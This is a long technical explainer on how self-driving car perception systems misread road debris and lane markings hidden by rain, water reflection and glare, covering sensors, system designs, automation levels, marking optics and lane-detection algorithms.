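# How self-driving cars misperceive ambiguous objects and rain-obscured lane markings

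## What the perception system of a self-driving car does

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computers steer, accelerate and brake for some or all of a journey. To do this, it needs a perception system, which consists of sensors and software that turn raw measurements into a description of the road, the objects on it and their motion. The rest of the software relies on that description, so errors in it tend to cause driving errors. The perception system has particular trouble with objects in the lane that are hard to identify and with lane markings obscured by rain.

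A real example of the first comes from 2025, when two Tesla enthusiasts left San Diego in a nearly new Model Y, hoping to cross the United States on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's driver assistance product, without taking over. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a metal ramp lying in the lane at roughly 75 mph. *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that the software neither braked nor swerved. The passenger had spotted the debris well ahead, as Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) points out from the video, but the driver did not get his hands to the wheel until the last second. From a distance, such a ramp may look like little more than a dark patch on the asphalt. It could as easily be a strip of tyre, a tar repair or a shadow, and the right response is different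 for each. The video also doesn't show whether the software missed the ramp or detected it and treated it as harmless.

The other, more ordinary scene is a two-lane road at dusk, just after rain. The wet surface reflects the sky and oncoming headlights in bright streaks that obscure the white lane lines. A person can usually stay roughly in lane by following the kerb or the car in front, but software that finds the lane from its paint loses its main evidence or mistakes a streak of glare for paint. Losing the lane even briefly can be fatal. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, cite a crash in which Tesla's older Autopilot system momentarily failed to detect lane markings and the car's owner died.

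### From measurement to movement

The classical way to build the software is as a chain of stages, beginning with sensing. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each stage.

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light reaching it from each direction. That is enough to read a sign or pick out a painted line, but not to measure distance directly. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a "point cloud", a set of positions in three dimensions. A radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Rain and fog hamper radar much less than they hamper a camera.

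Manufacturers disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, fits its sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, and reports a range of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Tesla relies on cameras. At 75 mph a car covers about 34 metres a second, so detecting an object at 500 metres would give about 15 seconds of warning, if the software can interpret a small, faint signal from that distance.

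Software can check several sensors against one another, which engineers call sensor fusion. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera image contains a stop sign, but lidar data show that the "sign" is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Waymo (2026), which describes the company's newer hardware, likewise presents lidar and radar as the backup when dirt or weather limits a camera's view. Both sources are a manufacturer's descriptions of its own product and give no error rates.

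Many cars also carry a stored map of the lanes, kerbs and signs recorded in an earlier survey. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) treats the map as one more input, comparable to a memory, and describes it as especially helpful in poor visibility. On the wet road at dusk, the map could supply the lane lines that the camera can no longer detect, provided the car can determine its own position on the map precisely enough, a task known as localisation. The map helps much less with the ramp, because the survey was made before the object fell off a truck. At most, the map can indicate that the object is not part of the road.

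The next step is detection, which determines whether an object is present and where it is. Classification then assigns the object to a category, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. In practice, one neural network often does both and outputs a labeled box around each object. A different kind of network performs semantic segmentation, which, as Yatbaz and colleagues explain, assigns a category to every pixel in the image instead of to whole objects. In both cases, the categories come from training, and a loose ramp may not fit any of them.

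A single image does not show motion, so tracking links the detections in one frame to those in the next, which lets the software estimate each object's speed and heading. Tracking can also keep an object in the description of the scene after the object goes out of view. If a car overtakes a lorry on the motorway and disappears behind it, Waymo's software considers that the car may still be there before merging.

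The software also has to work out where the lane runs and where the vehicle sits within it. It may use painted lines, the edge of the road, the map, or some combination of these. How well a car copes when the lines are no longer visible depends largely on which of these it uses.

Prediction forecasts where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, and a control layer converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. For the ramp, the options were to brake, steer round it or drive over it. To choose sensibly among them, the planner needs at least a rough estimate of the ramp's height and a description of the neighbouring lane, in addition to the detection of the ramp itself.

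Errors early in this chain affect the later stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. If the detection stage misses an obstacle, the later stages will miss it too, unless another sensor picks it up. If the software places the lane half a metre too far left, the planner will produce a smooth path that is off by the same amount.

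### Modular and end-to-end designs

Engineers call this chain a modular design. They build the stages separately and connect them through fixed outputs such as boxes, labels and lane lines. The design is attractive because after a failure someone can go through the logs and find the stage that went wrong. But Kapse notes that passing on only a box and a label leaves out the surrounding scene, which might have helped with the decision. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that engineers may tune a perception module to score well on detection measures that are only weakly related to good driving.

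An end-to-end system converts images, sometimes with lidar, radar or map data as well, directly into a path or into steering and acceleration. In 1989, the research vehicle ALVINN used a network with 29 hidden units to produce a steering direction from a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarser laser range image. Modern systems differ mostly in scale. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a modern driving network first learns to copy recorded human driving. Its developers then train it on rare situations, collected from the fleet or generated in simulation, using reinforcement learning that rewards results such as wider safety margins and fewer human interventions.

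Training adjusts the whole network to improve its final driving output, so the network can in principle retain whatever detail in the image helps with driving. It could steer round a ramp without having a category called "ramp", but only if its training had included enough similar objects. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of debris, which is the weakness of imitation that Nebot and Berrio Perez identify.

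Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Electrek reports that the car that hit the ramp was running version 13.9. Using a single network makes it harder to tell which step failed, or whether the system has separate steps at all.

The two designs are more alike than their names suggest. Guan and colleagues observe that many systems now described as end-to-end still contain internal maps of occupied space, representations of individual objects and lane geometry. They are called end-to-end because developers train all the parts together towards a driving goal. Waymo's current system is one such hybrid. Waymo trains the whole model together, but according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer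 of software on the car checks every path it proposes. The commentary site Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, finds that Waymo and Tesla use similar ideas.

Experts still disagree about how much explicit structure a safe car needs. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that by 2024–2025 end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular ones in performance and passenger comfort. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo's own post gives no figures comparing the designs, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) remarks that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour its head start. Axios treats the question as open, which seems right.

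### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

The driver in the ramp crash was supposed to be watching the road, which affects what one can conclude from the crash. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system controls speed and steering together, but the driver must monitor the road at all times and be ready to act. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, which makes it driver assistance despite its name. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. Waymo's robotaxis, at Level 4, are the best-known example.

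Most automated driving systems do this only within an operational design domain, the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive the car. These conditions can include limits on geography, traffic, speed and roadway (ANSI, 2018). Draft United Nations rules also required manufacturers to specify environmental conditions, including weather and lighting (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations do not cover driver assistance (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

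If heavy rain lies outside an automated driving system's domain, the system has to recognise the rain and respond. A Level 3 car can hand control back to a person, while a Level 4 car has to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. With driver assistance, the fallback is always the driver, and people are not very good in that role. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how drivers grow less vigilant when a system copes well with routine driving. It reports an October 2026 crash in which a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of Californian motorway and struck a patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

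Evidence about failures comes from both kinds of system and does not carry over easily from one to the other. An attentive driver can catch a perception error before it causes a crash, so a Level 2 system's clean record may be partly due to the driver. The two kinds of car also often carry different sensors. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US road safety regulator's page on its reporting rules, describes further problems with official crash counts. Companies must report a crash involving an automated driving system if it caused property damage above a threshold, even when nobody was hurt. They must report a Level 2 crash only if it involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Makers of Level 2 cars may also never hear of a crash, because the cars are mostly privately owned and some transmit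 little data. NHTSA does not adjust the totals for distance driven, and comparing them directly is likely to make driver assistance look safer than it is.

### Counting false alarms and misses

Laboratory tests avoid some of these problems by running the perception software on recorded scenes in which people have already marked the correct answers. The software can then either raise a false alarm, by reporting a hazard that is not there, or miss a real hazard.

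Suppose a set of recordings contains 120 real obstacles. The software reports 100, of which 80 are real. That makes 80 true detections, 20 false alarms and 40 misses. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real obstacles that the software found:

Precision = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80

Recall = 80 / (80 + 40) = 0.67

The F1 score combines them into one number, the harmonic mean, which stays low if either of the two is low:

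F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Researchers use the same measures for lane markings, counting lines or pixels instead of obstacles. They must also decide how closely a reported box or line must match the marked one to count as correct, and a stricter rule lowers every score.

F1 gives false alarms and misses the same weight, which makes it an awkward measure for driving. Detection software normally attaches a confidence value to each candidate and reports only those above a threshold. If the developers lowered that threshold, the same software might find 100 of the 120 obstacles but raise 60 false alarms. Precision would fall to 0.63 and recall would rise to 0.83. F1 would drop slightly, to 0.71, even though the software would miss half as many obstacles. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the car responds to a false alarm. Slowing a little for a shadow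 does almost no harm, but braking hard for one on a busy motorway can cause a crash.

All of these scores depend on the marked answers. There are none on the road, as Yatbaz and colleagues stress, so a moving car can only estimate how well its perception system is doing.

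## How water and glare hide road markings from a camera

On the wet road at dusk, water redirects the light, so the lane lines are faint in the camera image even before software examines it.

By day, white paint stands out because it scatters light in all directions, including towards the camera, while asphalt absorbs most of the light. On an unlit road at night, the camera relies almost entirely on light from the car's headlights. Plain paint scatters that light in all directions too, so only a small fraction returns to the car.

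### How glass beads return headlight

Road crews embed small glass or ceramic beads in the surface of the marking. Each bead acts as a lens. Light from a headlight bends as it enters the bead, converges towards the back, scatters off the pigment there and bends again on its way out, leaving in roughly the direction it came from, an effect called retroreflection. The camera usually sits less than a metre above the headlights, close enough to catch much of the returning light. Engineers express the effect as retroreflectivity, the brightness of the marking divided by the amount of headlight illumination falling on it, in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lux).

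How well a bead works depends on its refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light. Air has an index of 1.0 and water about 1.33. What counts is the ratio *m* between the index of the bead and that of whatever surrounds it. For a bead of radius *R*, light from a distant source comes to a focus at a distance *f* from the bead's centre:

f = mR / (2(m − 1))

Ideally, a bead focuses light on its back surface, one radius from its center (f = R). A bead with an index of 1.9 comes close in air, focusing light at 1.06R. A film of water over the bead lowers the relative index to 1.9/1.33, or 1.43, and moves the focus out to 1.67R. The light then falls on a wide patch of pigment instead of a point and returns as a broad, weak cone that mostly misses the camera. A cheaper bead with an index of 1.5 focuses light at 1.5R in air and 4.4R under water, where it barely works as a retroreflector.

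The formula is an approximation for rays near the middle of the bead, but it agrees with practice. *Visibility of Lane Markings for Machine Vision* (van der Kooij, 2021) reports that beads with an index of 1.9 work best in dry conditions and beads with an index of 2.4 work better in wet ones, so manufacturers usually mix the two. Under water, a 2.4 bead focuses light at 1.12R, which is nearly as good as a 1.9 bead on a dry road.

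### The wet road as a mirror

Water also fills the small hollows in the asphalt, leaving a smoother surface. Dry asphalt scatters light from the sky and from lamps in all directions, while a smooth film of water reflects it as a mirror does, at the same angle at which it arrived. This is called specular reflection.

The Fresnel equations give the share of light that a smooth surface reflects. Suppose light meets the water at an angle θ from the vertical and continues below the surface at an angle φ, where sin θ = 1.33 sin φ. The reflected shares for the two polarisations of light are:

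Rs = ((cos θ − 1.33 cos φ) / (cos θ + 1.33 cos φ))²

Rp = ((1.33 cos θ − cos φ) / (1.33 cos θ + cos φ))²

For ordinary unpolarised light, the answer is the average of the two. Take a camera 1.4 m above the road and a point 16 m ahead. The line of sight meets the road at θ = 85°, which makes φ about 48.5°. Rs is then 0.67 and Rp is 0.49, so the water reflects about 58% of the light. The same calculation for other distances shows how quickly the mirror strengthens:

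| Point on the road | Angle from the vertical | Share of light reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Straight down | 0° | 2% |
| 5 m ahead | 74° | 20% |
| 16 m ahead | 85° | 58% |
| 40 m ahead | 88° | 80% |

Someone looking down at a puddle can see the bottom, but water reflects more light at shallow angles, so a camera pointed 40 m up a wet road receives mostly an upside-down image of the sky, the lamps and the oncoming cars. Headlights sit lower than the camera, so their beams meet the water at an even shallower angle. About 78% of the light from a headlight 0.65 m high that reaches a point 16 m ahead reflects off the water without reaching the paint. Of the light that the paint sends back towards the camera, 58% reflects back down from the underside of the water surface.

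These figures are for still, perfectly smooth water. On a real road, stones often stick up through the film of water and raindrops ripple it, so the reflection is weaker and patchier. The patches can form the sharp-edged streaks that software mistakes for paint.

### Marking contrast and stray light

Marking contrast puts a number on how well a line stands out:

Marking contrast = (marking brightness − road brightness) / road brightness

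If the marking has a brightness of 30 units and the road 10, the contrast is (30 − 10)/10 = 2.0. When an oncoming car's headlights shine into the camera, some of the light scatters off dust, the windscreen and the surfaces inside the lens, and spreads over the whole picture as veiling glare. If the glare adds 40 units everywhere, the marking rises to 70 and the road to 50, so the contrast drops to (70 − 50)/50 = 0.4.

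The paint is still 20 units brighter than the asphalt, and software could subtract the glare if it were perfectly even. But glare varies across the image, and random sensor noise grows with the amount of light. The camera may also shorten its exposure to cope with the brightness, which shrinks the 20-unit difference. Sky reflected in a water film has a similar effect because it adds light to both paint and asphalt.

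Wet asphalt looks darker than dry asphalt, and a darker road raises the contrast ratio because the ratio is calculated by dividing by the road's brightness. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024) caution in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* that this can inflate the measured ratio even while the marking becomes harder to see.

### Low sun and the limits of the sensor

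Each pixel of a camera sensor has a maximum reading, and light beyond that level does not raise it. Engineers call this saturation. If the pixels showing the paint and the asphalt all reach the maximum, the image has no contrast between the two.

The sun is so much brighter than asphalt that one ordinary exposure cannot capture both. A camera facing a low sun can use a shorter exposure to avoid washing out the image, but the road may then come out nearly black. High-dynamic-range imaging combines several exposures, taking the bright areas from the short ones and the dark areas from the long ones.

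Moumene and Benkedadra (2021), in *Enhanced Road Lane Detection Facing Sun Glare*, tested whether merging exposures helps, using 2,413 frames from a moving vehicle facing the sun. They trained a small neural network to merge three exposures, then ran two conventional line-finding methods on the merged images and on the camera's normal automatic exposures. Merging raised the share of lines found from 5% to 67% for the first method and from 8% to 51% for the second. False alarms fell from 35% to 11% of the first method's reports and from 49% to 17% of the second's.

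Much of the missing detail was therefore recoverable, though even the better method missed a third of the lines. Merging also took about 150 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 75 mph travels 5 metres. A wider brightness range doesn't reduce veiling glare, because the stray light mixes with light from the road before reaching the sensor.

Low sun can create false lines as well as hide real ones. *High Performance Pavement Markings Enhancing Human, Camera and LiDAR Detection* (Tshabangu and Nuyttens, 2023) describes a French track test that included black masking tape, which road crews use to cover old lines during roadworks. The camera system ignored the tape until the vehicle faced a low sun. Then the glossy tape reflected the sun more strongly than the dull road, and the system mistook it for a marking. Both authors work for 3M, which makes road markings and supplied all the products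 in the test, though this result is unfavorable to its tape.

### Drops on the windscreen

Most forward cameras look out through the windscreen, so rain on the glass can spoil the image even where the road is clearly visible. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) explains that water is transparent to visible light, so a drop acts as an unwanted lens. It bends the light and blurs that part of the image. Because the camera focuses on the distant road, a small drop on the glass appears as a large smudge. At night, a thin streak left by the wiper can smear a headlight into a long bright band.

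A 2021 test by AAA, the American motoring organisation, comes close to isolating this effect. Its engineers mounted a water tank on the test cars and, according to Good Morning America, placed a nozzle above the windscreen to spray the whole glass. Autonomous Vehicle International adds that the water did not reach the pavement or the tyres. The lane markings therefore stayed dry, and their beads worked normally. Even so, AAA's *Rained Out* reports that cars with lane-keeping assistance strayed outside their lane 69% of the time. When the engineers stamped the windscreens with a mixture of insects, dirt and water instead, they found only minor differences. Dirt probably had less effect because it blocks small patches of the view, whereas flowing water distorts nearly all of it.

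Carmakers place the camera behind a part of the glass that the wiper sweeps, but drops collect again between strokes. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) finds limits in the other remedies it reviews. Water-repellent surfaces reduce the immediate effect of rain but do not protect fully in continuous use, and sprays are temporary. A lens that vibrates to shake off drops needs its own power supply and control electronics, and serves only one camera. The paper proposes blowing the water away with compressed air.

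### How much contrast a camera needs

Researchers have mostly failed to find a single minimum contrast above which cameras detect lane markings and below which they do not. With such a number, road authorities could measure their markings and repaint the ones that fall short.

Van der Kooij summarises a 2018 experiment at a former US air base, in which Pike, Barrette and Carlson drove past many kinds of marking with a camera made by Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance systems. The camera gave a confidence rating from 0 to 3. Ratings of at least 2 were associated with a marking contrast of 2.8 or more on dry days, 2.4 at night and 2.1 on wet nights. Glare prevented the researchers from evaluating wet days.

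Later work casts doubt on a single contrast cut-off for detection. In an indoor chamber that can produce fog and rain, researchers tested a car's marking detection at night while a calibrated camera measured the contrast. The system never detected the marking below one contrast threshold and always detected it above a second, higher one. Between the two, contrast did not predict the outcome. In heavy rain, the system never detected the marking.

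One reason for the undecided band is that contrast doesn't measure how sharp a marking's edges are or how much else on the road resembles an edge. Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*. They drove a test car over nine 100-metre segments of a German motorway in four conditions and analysed the markings 10 to 30 metres ahead. Some markings were flat, and others were structured, with irregular lumps of plastic 2.5 to 4 mm high that water can drain between.

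Besides contrast, the team calculated an edge score. Edge-finding software needs a threshold for how abrupt a change in brightness must be to count as an edge. A score above 1 means that some threshold would catch 80% of the marking's edges while rejecting 99% of the other potential edges on the road. The average results for white markings were:

| Condition | Flat: contrast | Flat: edge score | Structured: contrast | Structured: edge score |
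|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.67 | 6.0 | 0.63 | 7.6 |
| Night, dry | 4.98 | 22.5 | 4.87 | 24.0 |
| Night, wet | 1.16 | 1.2 | 3.98 | 5.0 |

Flat markings had clearly lower edge scores on a wet night than on a dry day, even though their contrast was higher. Water had blurred their borders, and traffic signs reflected in the road had added false edges. Four of the six flat markings scored below 1 on the wet night, while all eight structured markings stayed above 1. It was raining only lightly at the time, at about 1 mm an hour.

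The daytime contrasts are also far below the 2.8 from the air base, yet the edges were clear. Biermeier and colleagues suspect that the white paint had saturated their camera, which would limit the measured contrast no matter how bright the paint was. A threshold from one camera apparently can't be used as a standard for another.

Certad and colleagues tested how well software detects markings when contrast is almost gone. On an Austrian proving ground, they drove a car running open-source driver assistance software past flat and structured markings, using a rain simulator set to 35 mm an hour and a powerful lamp to create glare. They used a different contrast formula, which divides by the sum of the two brightnesses, so the table below converts their figures to marking contrast and lists them with the probability that the software detected the marking.

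| Test condition | Flat: contrast | Flat: detection | Structured: contrast | Structured: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 2.9 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 0.84 |
| Dusk, dry, glare | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Day, rain | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Dusk, rain, glare | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Night, wet road, glare | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

Cutting the contrast from 2.9 to 0.63 hardly affected detection of the flat markings. The serious failures occurred when contrast was close to zero, and even then the software found the flat line about half the time. Certad and colleagues could not identify a minimum contrast for detection, which they attribute to the software's use of edges and other road features. They report a correlation between contrast and detection of 0.85 for flat markings and 0.42 for structured ones, but each is based on only five conditions. The car moved at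 only 8 to 30 km/h, so the tests did not cover motorway speeds.

Artificial rain adds further uncertainty because a facility's nominal rainfall may not match what a sensor would encounter in natural rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes a method for checking how credible such simulations are.

### Wet roads with and without glare

In *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings*, Pike, Clear and colleagues (2019) studied water and glare together. They placed white and yellow markings in a rain tunnel at night, under continuous rain, and recorded how confidently a Mobileye lane departure warning system detected them, with and without headlights shining towards the camera.

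The combination of a marking's retroreflectivity under water and its whiteness in diffuse light predicted detection, but neither explained the results alone. The researchers suggest that the system uses both distant parts of the line, which it detects from light returned by the beads, and nearby parts, where the whiteness of the paint matters more. Dirt and wear reduce that whiteness. With glare, the same combination predicted detection wherever the system found some markings more often than others.

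den Otter (2023), in *Impact of improved lane marking properties on the performance of Lane Keeping*, separated water from glare more cleanly. On a Dutch test track, drivers took three cars past four kinds of marking at 80 km/h, on a dry surface one day and on a constantly watered surface the next, for 414 valid runs. No rain fell, so the windscreens stayed clear. In complete darkness, with no street lights and no oncoming traffic, the cars detected every marking on every run, wet or dry.

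The failures occurred when there was other light in the scene. Compared with driving away from the sun by day, detection was 4.5 to 5 times less likely when driving towards the sun or oncoming traffic, and about 11 times less likely when facing oncoming main beams. Overall, detection was 3.3 times more likely on the dry surface than on the wet one. These ratios come from a logistic regression, so they probably compare odds, not percentages. If a car detected a marking in 90% of runs, the odds would be 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by 3.3 would lower detection to about 73%, and dividing them by 11 would lower it to 45%.

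den Otter also found that whiter markings did not necessarily help, because a bright source shining into the camera can cancel the gain in contrast. This is the veiling-glare arithmetic at work on a real track.

Lane detection suffers less on ordinary roads, at least in mild weather. Van der Kooij drove three cars a total of 460 km on Dutch provincial roads and filmed the dashboard displays that showed whether each car had found its lane. A Hyundai with a single standard camera found both lines 97% of the time on dry nights and 87.3% on wet ones. An Audi that added infrared to its camera did worst in dry daylight, at 76%, and best at sunset, at 91.4%, although the sunset data were sparse. The make of car apparently mattered as much as the weather. An earlier Delft field test by Reddy, which van der Kooij cites, recorded a larger drop, from 94.7% on dark, dry roads without street lights to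 61.6% on dark, wet roads with them.

Neither contrast nor retroreflectivity significantly predicted detection in van der Kooij's regression. This is only weak evidence that they don't affect detection, because the retroreflectivity readings were two years old and the script that measured contrast became unstable where the road had double lines, giving some values above 500. The drives also included no heavy rain or glare off the wet road. However, profiled (also called structured) markings made detection six to eight times more likely for the Audi and helped the Hyundai less.

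### Markings made for wet nights

Structured markings work in the wet because their raised parts stand above the water, so the beads there still have air around them. In the German motorway study, the structured markings had lower average retroreflectivity than the flat ones when dry (162 against 232 mcd/m²/lux), but more than three times their contrast on the wet night. All-weather markings instead add beads with a refractive index of 2.4, which still work under water, and a marking can combine these beads with a raised structure.

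Much of the supporting evidence comes from companies that sell these products. Tshabangu and Nuyttens report that of the seven markings in the French test, only those with the 1.9 and 2.4 bead mix remained detectable on wet and rainy nights. The marking manufacturer SWARCO says, in an account published by the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, that cameras and lidar detected its structured marking in every test. A related company, M. Swarovski, employs two of the Austrian study's four authors and one of the German study's four. The manufacturers 3M and Triflex supplied the new markings and two of the cars for the Delft track test.

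The physics and the independent road data support the general claim, but structured markings are not always easier to detect. In the Austrian test at dusk, with rain and glare together, the software detected them less often than flat ones, 0.39 against 0.53. They also had slightly lower contrast by day, possibly because their bumps cast small shadows. Certad and colleagues conclude that better markings could reduce the effect of rain, but that glare remains an unsolved problem for systems that rely on a camera.

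Colour can also help distinguish markings from the road. The German team measured how much yellower yellow roadworks lines were than the road, and found very high contrast in daylight, since almost nothing else on a road is yellow. But on the wet night, the lines' average edge score was only 0.2. Many yellow markings look much less yellow in headlight reflected through their beads than they do in daylight.

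Markings also lose retroreflectivity over time. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Seeing the Road in Low-Visibility Conditions* recommends at least 50 mcd/m²/lux in continuous rain, based on what human drivers can see. It suggests starting at 200 so that a marking lasts an average of four years before falling to the minimum. But the study behind the minimum, Barrette and Pike's *Human Factors Assessment of Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity* (2021), cites earlier findings that markings lose about 7% of their wet retroreflectivity each month. At that compounded rate, a marking would go from 200 to 50 in about 19 months.

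Whether wet-reflective markings prevent crashes is harder to establish, and the available figures are for traffic with mostly human drivers. Slides by Peterson for Minnesota's transport department include a Michigan comparison of the three years before and after new markings were added. Crashes on wet nights fell by 28%, but so did crashes of all kinds. If the markings were responsible, crashes should have fallen more on wet nights than on dry days. The later years also included the COVID-19 pandemic, and Peterson acknowledges that nobody could determine how much of the fall it caused.

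## How lane-finding software works and how it fails in rain

Lane-finding software works out where the edges of the lane run from the camera image, usually as curves measured in metres ahead of the car and to either side. On a wet road, several things can look like a lane edge. A lamp reflected in the water leaves a bright streak. A tar seam, where a road crew has sealed a crack, forms a long thin line that may shine when wet. The tyres of earlier traffic push water aside and leave two bands along the lane. Water also lowers the contrast of the real marking, which may become too faint to find. Some methods are more affected than others by each of these problems.

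### Edges and straight lines

The oldest methods need no training data. *Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking in Challenging Conditions* (Sultana, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly recent example for rain, snow and tunnels. It first smooths the image with a filter that averages each pixel with neighbours of similar brightness, which reduces noise but keeps edges sharp. An edge detector then measures how abruptly the brightness changes at each pixel. It keeps pixels where the change exceeds an upper threshold, along with any connected pixels where the change exceeds a lower one. Sultana and colleagues set these thresholds low, at 30 and 10, to catch worn or blurred paint. A mask discards everything outside a trapezoid covering the road just ahead.

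That leaves a scatter of edge pixels, and the Hough transform finds the straight lines among them by voting. The equation of a straight line in the image is:

ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ

Here ρ is the distance from the corner of the image to the line, and θ is the direction in which that distance is measured. Each edge pixel votes for every combination of ρ and θ whose line passes through it. If 200 edge pixels lie along one marking, they all vote for the same combination, while votes from stray pixels scatter. Dashed or worn markings can still be detected because gaps don't subtract votes.

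The software then checks the angle of each line it has selected. A left marking should slope at about 45° in the image and a right marking at about 135°, with a tolerance that depends on the camera's position. The software discards lines outside that tolerance and uses the longest remaining line on each side as the lane edge.

The angle check should remove most lamp reflections. A reflection in wet asphalt stretches from the lamp towards the camera, so it runs almost straight down the image, whereas the edges of the lane slant. A tar seam is harder to reject because it follows the road and slants as the markings do. If the real marking is dashed, a continuous seam on the same side may also be the longer line, in which case the software picks it. The software can pick the edge of a tyre track through water for the same reason.

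When the paint disappears, the software expects each marking to be within a narrow band around its horizontal position in the previous frame. Sultana and colleagues report an average detection rate of 97.55% on two sets of driving videos with difficult scenes, at about 22 milliseconds per frame. The detection rate doesn't show how often the software accepted a false line, an obvious risk with such low thresholds.

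### Labelling pixels

A segmentation network estimates the probability that each pixel in an image belongs to a lane line. Other software then groups the likely pixels into separate lines and fits a curve to each. One well-known network, SCNN, passes information across the image row by row and column by column, so a clear stretch of line can raise the probabilities in a fainter stretch further along.

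A streak as bright and narrow as paint can raise the probabilities along its whole length. The grouping step may then report an extra line, or merge the streak with a nearby marking and bend the fitted curve towards the streak. Where the marking is missing, there may be no pixels to group. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that on simulated rural roads, SCNN, trained without snow, placed 92% of lane points correctly in summer scenes and 4% when deep snow covered the road.

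Another option is to label the lane instead of its lines. Michalke, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Where can I drive?*, trained a small network at Bosch, the car parts supplier, to mark the pixels of the car's own lane up to the vehicle ahead. Their roughly 5,000 labelled frames, most of them used for training, came from drives on which harsh conditions had made the test car's ordinary lane-keeping unavailable. On 17 half-minute sequences, the network did better than a Hough-based method in heavy rain, in sun after rain and where the lines had faded. It did worse in direct sun, which the training data did not include.

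That comparison measured how often the software found a plausible corridor more than whether the corridor was correct. A frame counted as a success if the detected corridor was 2 to 6 metres wide and reached at least 0.7 seconds ahead, so a plausible corridor in the wrong place would have passed. But on about 500 labelled test frames, the network's corridor overlapped the correct one by 97.6%, which suggests that large errors were rare.

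### Rows, preset lines and curves

A row-by-row detector makes far fewer decisions than one that labels every pixel. It divides the image into, say, 50 rows of 100 cells. For each lane line, it picks the cell in each row where the line most probably lies, or reports that the line is absent from that row. Four lines require 200 choices, compared with 921,600 pixel labels for a 1280 by 720 image. Each choice can draw on the whole image, including the kerb and the traffic.

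This changes what the software outputs when the paint is hidden. In the SnowyLane tests, a row-by-row network called UFLD, also trained without snow, fell only from 82% to 62% in deep snow, where SCNN had collapsed. Those scores allow an error of 5 pixels in the image. But when Gamerdinger and colleagues measured position on the road, with a tolerance of 10 cm, UFLD scored only 14%. It had probably learned roughly where lanes lie in images from that simulator. Such an output could be more dangerous for the car's planning software than no lane at all, because it looks normal.

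Anchor-based detectors start with many preset lines across the image. For each one, the network collects image features along the line, gives it a confidence score and corrects its horizontal position row by row. A final step keeps only the most confident line from each group of near-duplicates. A tar seam in the middle of the lane may therefore be detected as an extra lane line. A seam close to a faint wet marking may replace the marking if the seam gets the higher score.

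Some other detectors find key points along the markings and link them into lines, while others output the few numbers that define a curve. A curve easily bridges gaps in the paint, but a streak near one end can shift the whole curve.

### Local maps from several cameras

The planner needs the lane in metres, so many networks convert the camera image into a view from above, called a bird's-eye view. Early versions assumed a flat road. Boo, Joung and colleagues (2026), in *HSDF-Lane*, explain that this distorts the lane wherever the road rises or dips, and the size of the error is easy to work out. For a camera at height *h* and a point on the road at distance *X* that has risen by *z*, the flat-road calculation gives:

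Apparent distance = X × h / (h − z)

If the camera is 1.4 m above the road and the road rises 0.3 m over 40 m, a point 40 m ahead appears to be 51 m away. Sideways distances are overestimated by the same factor, so a marking 1.75 m to the side appears to be 2.23 m to the side, an error of almost half a metre even on a dry road.

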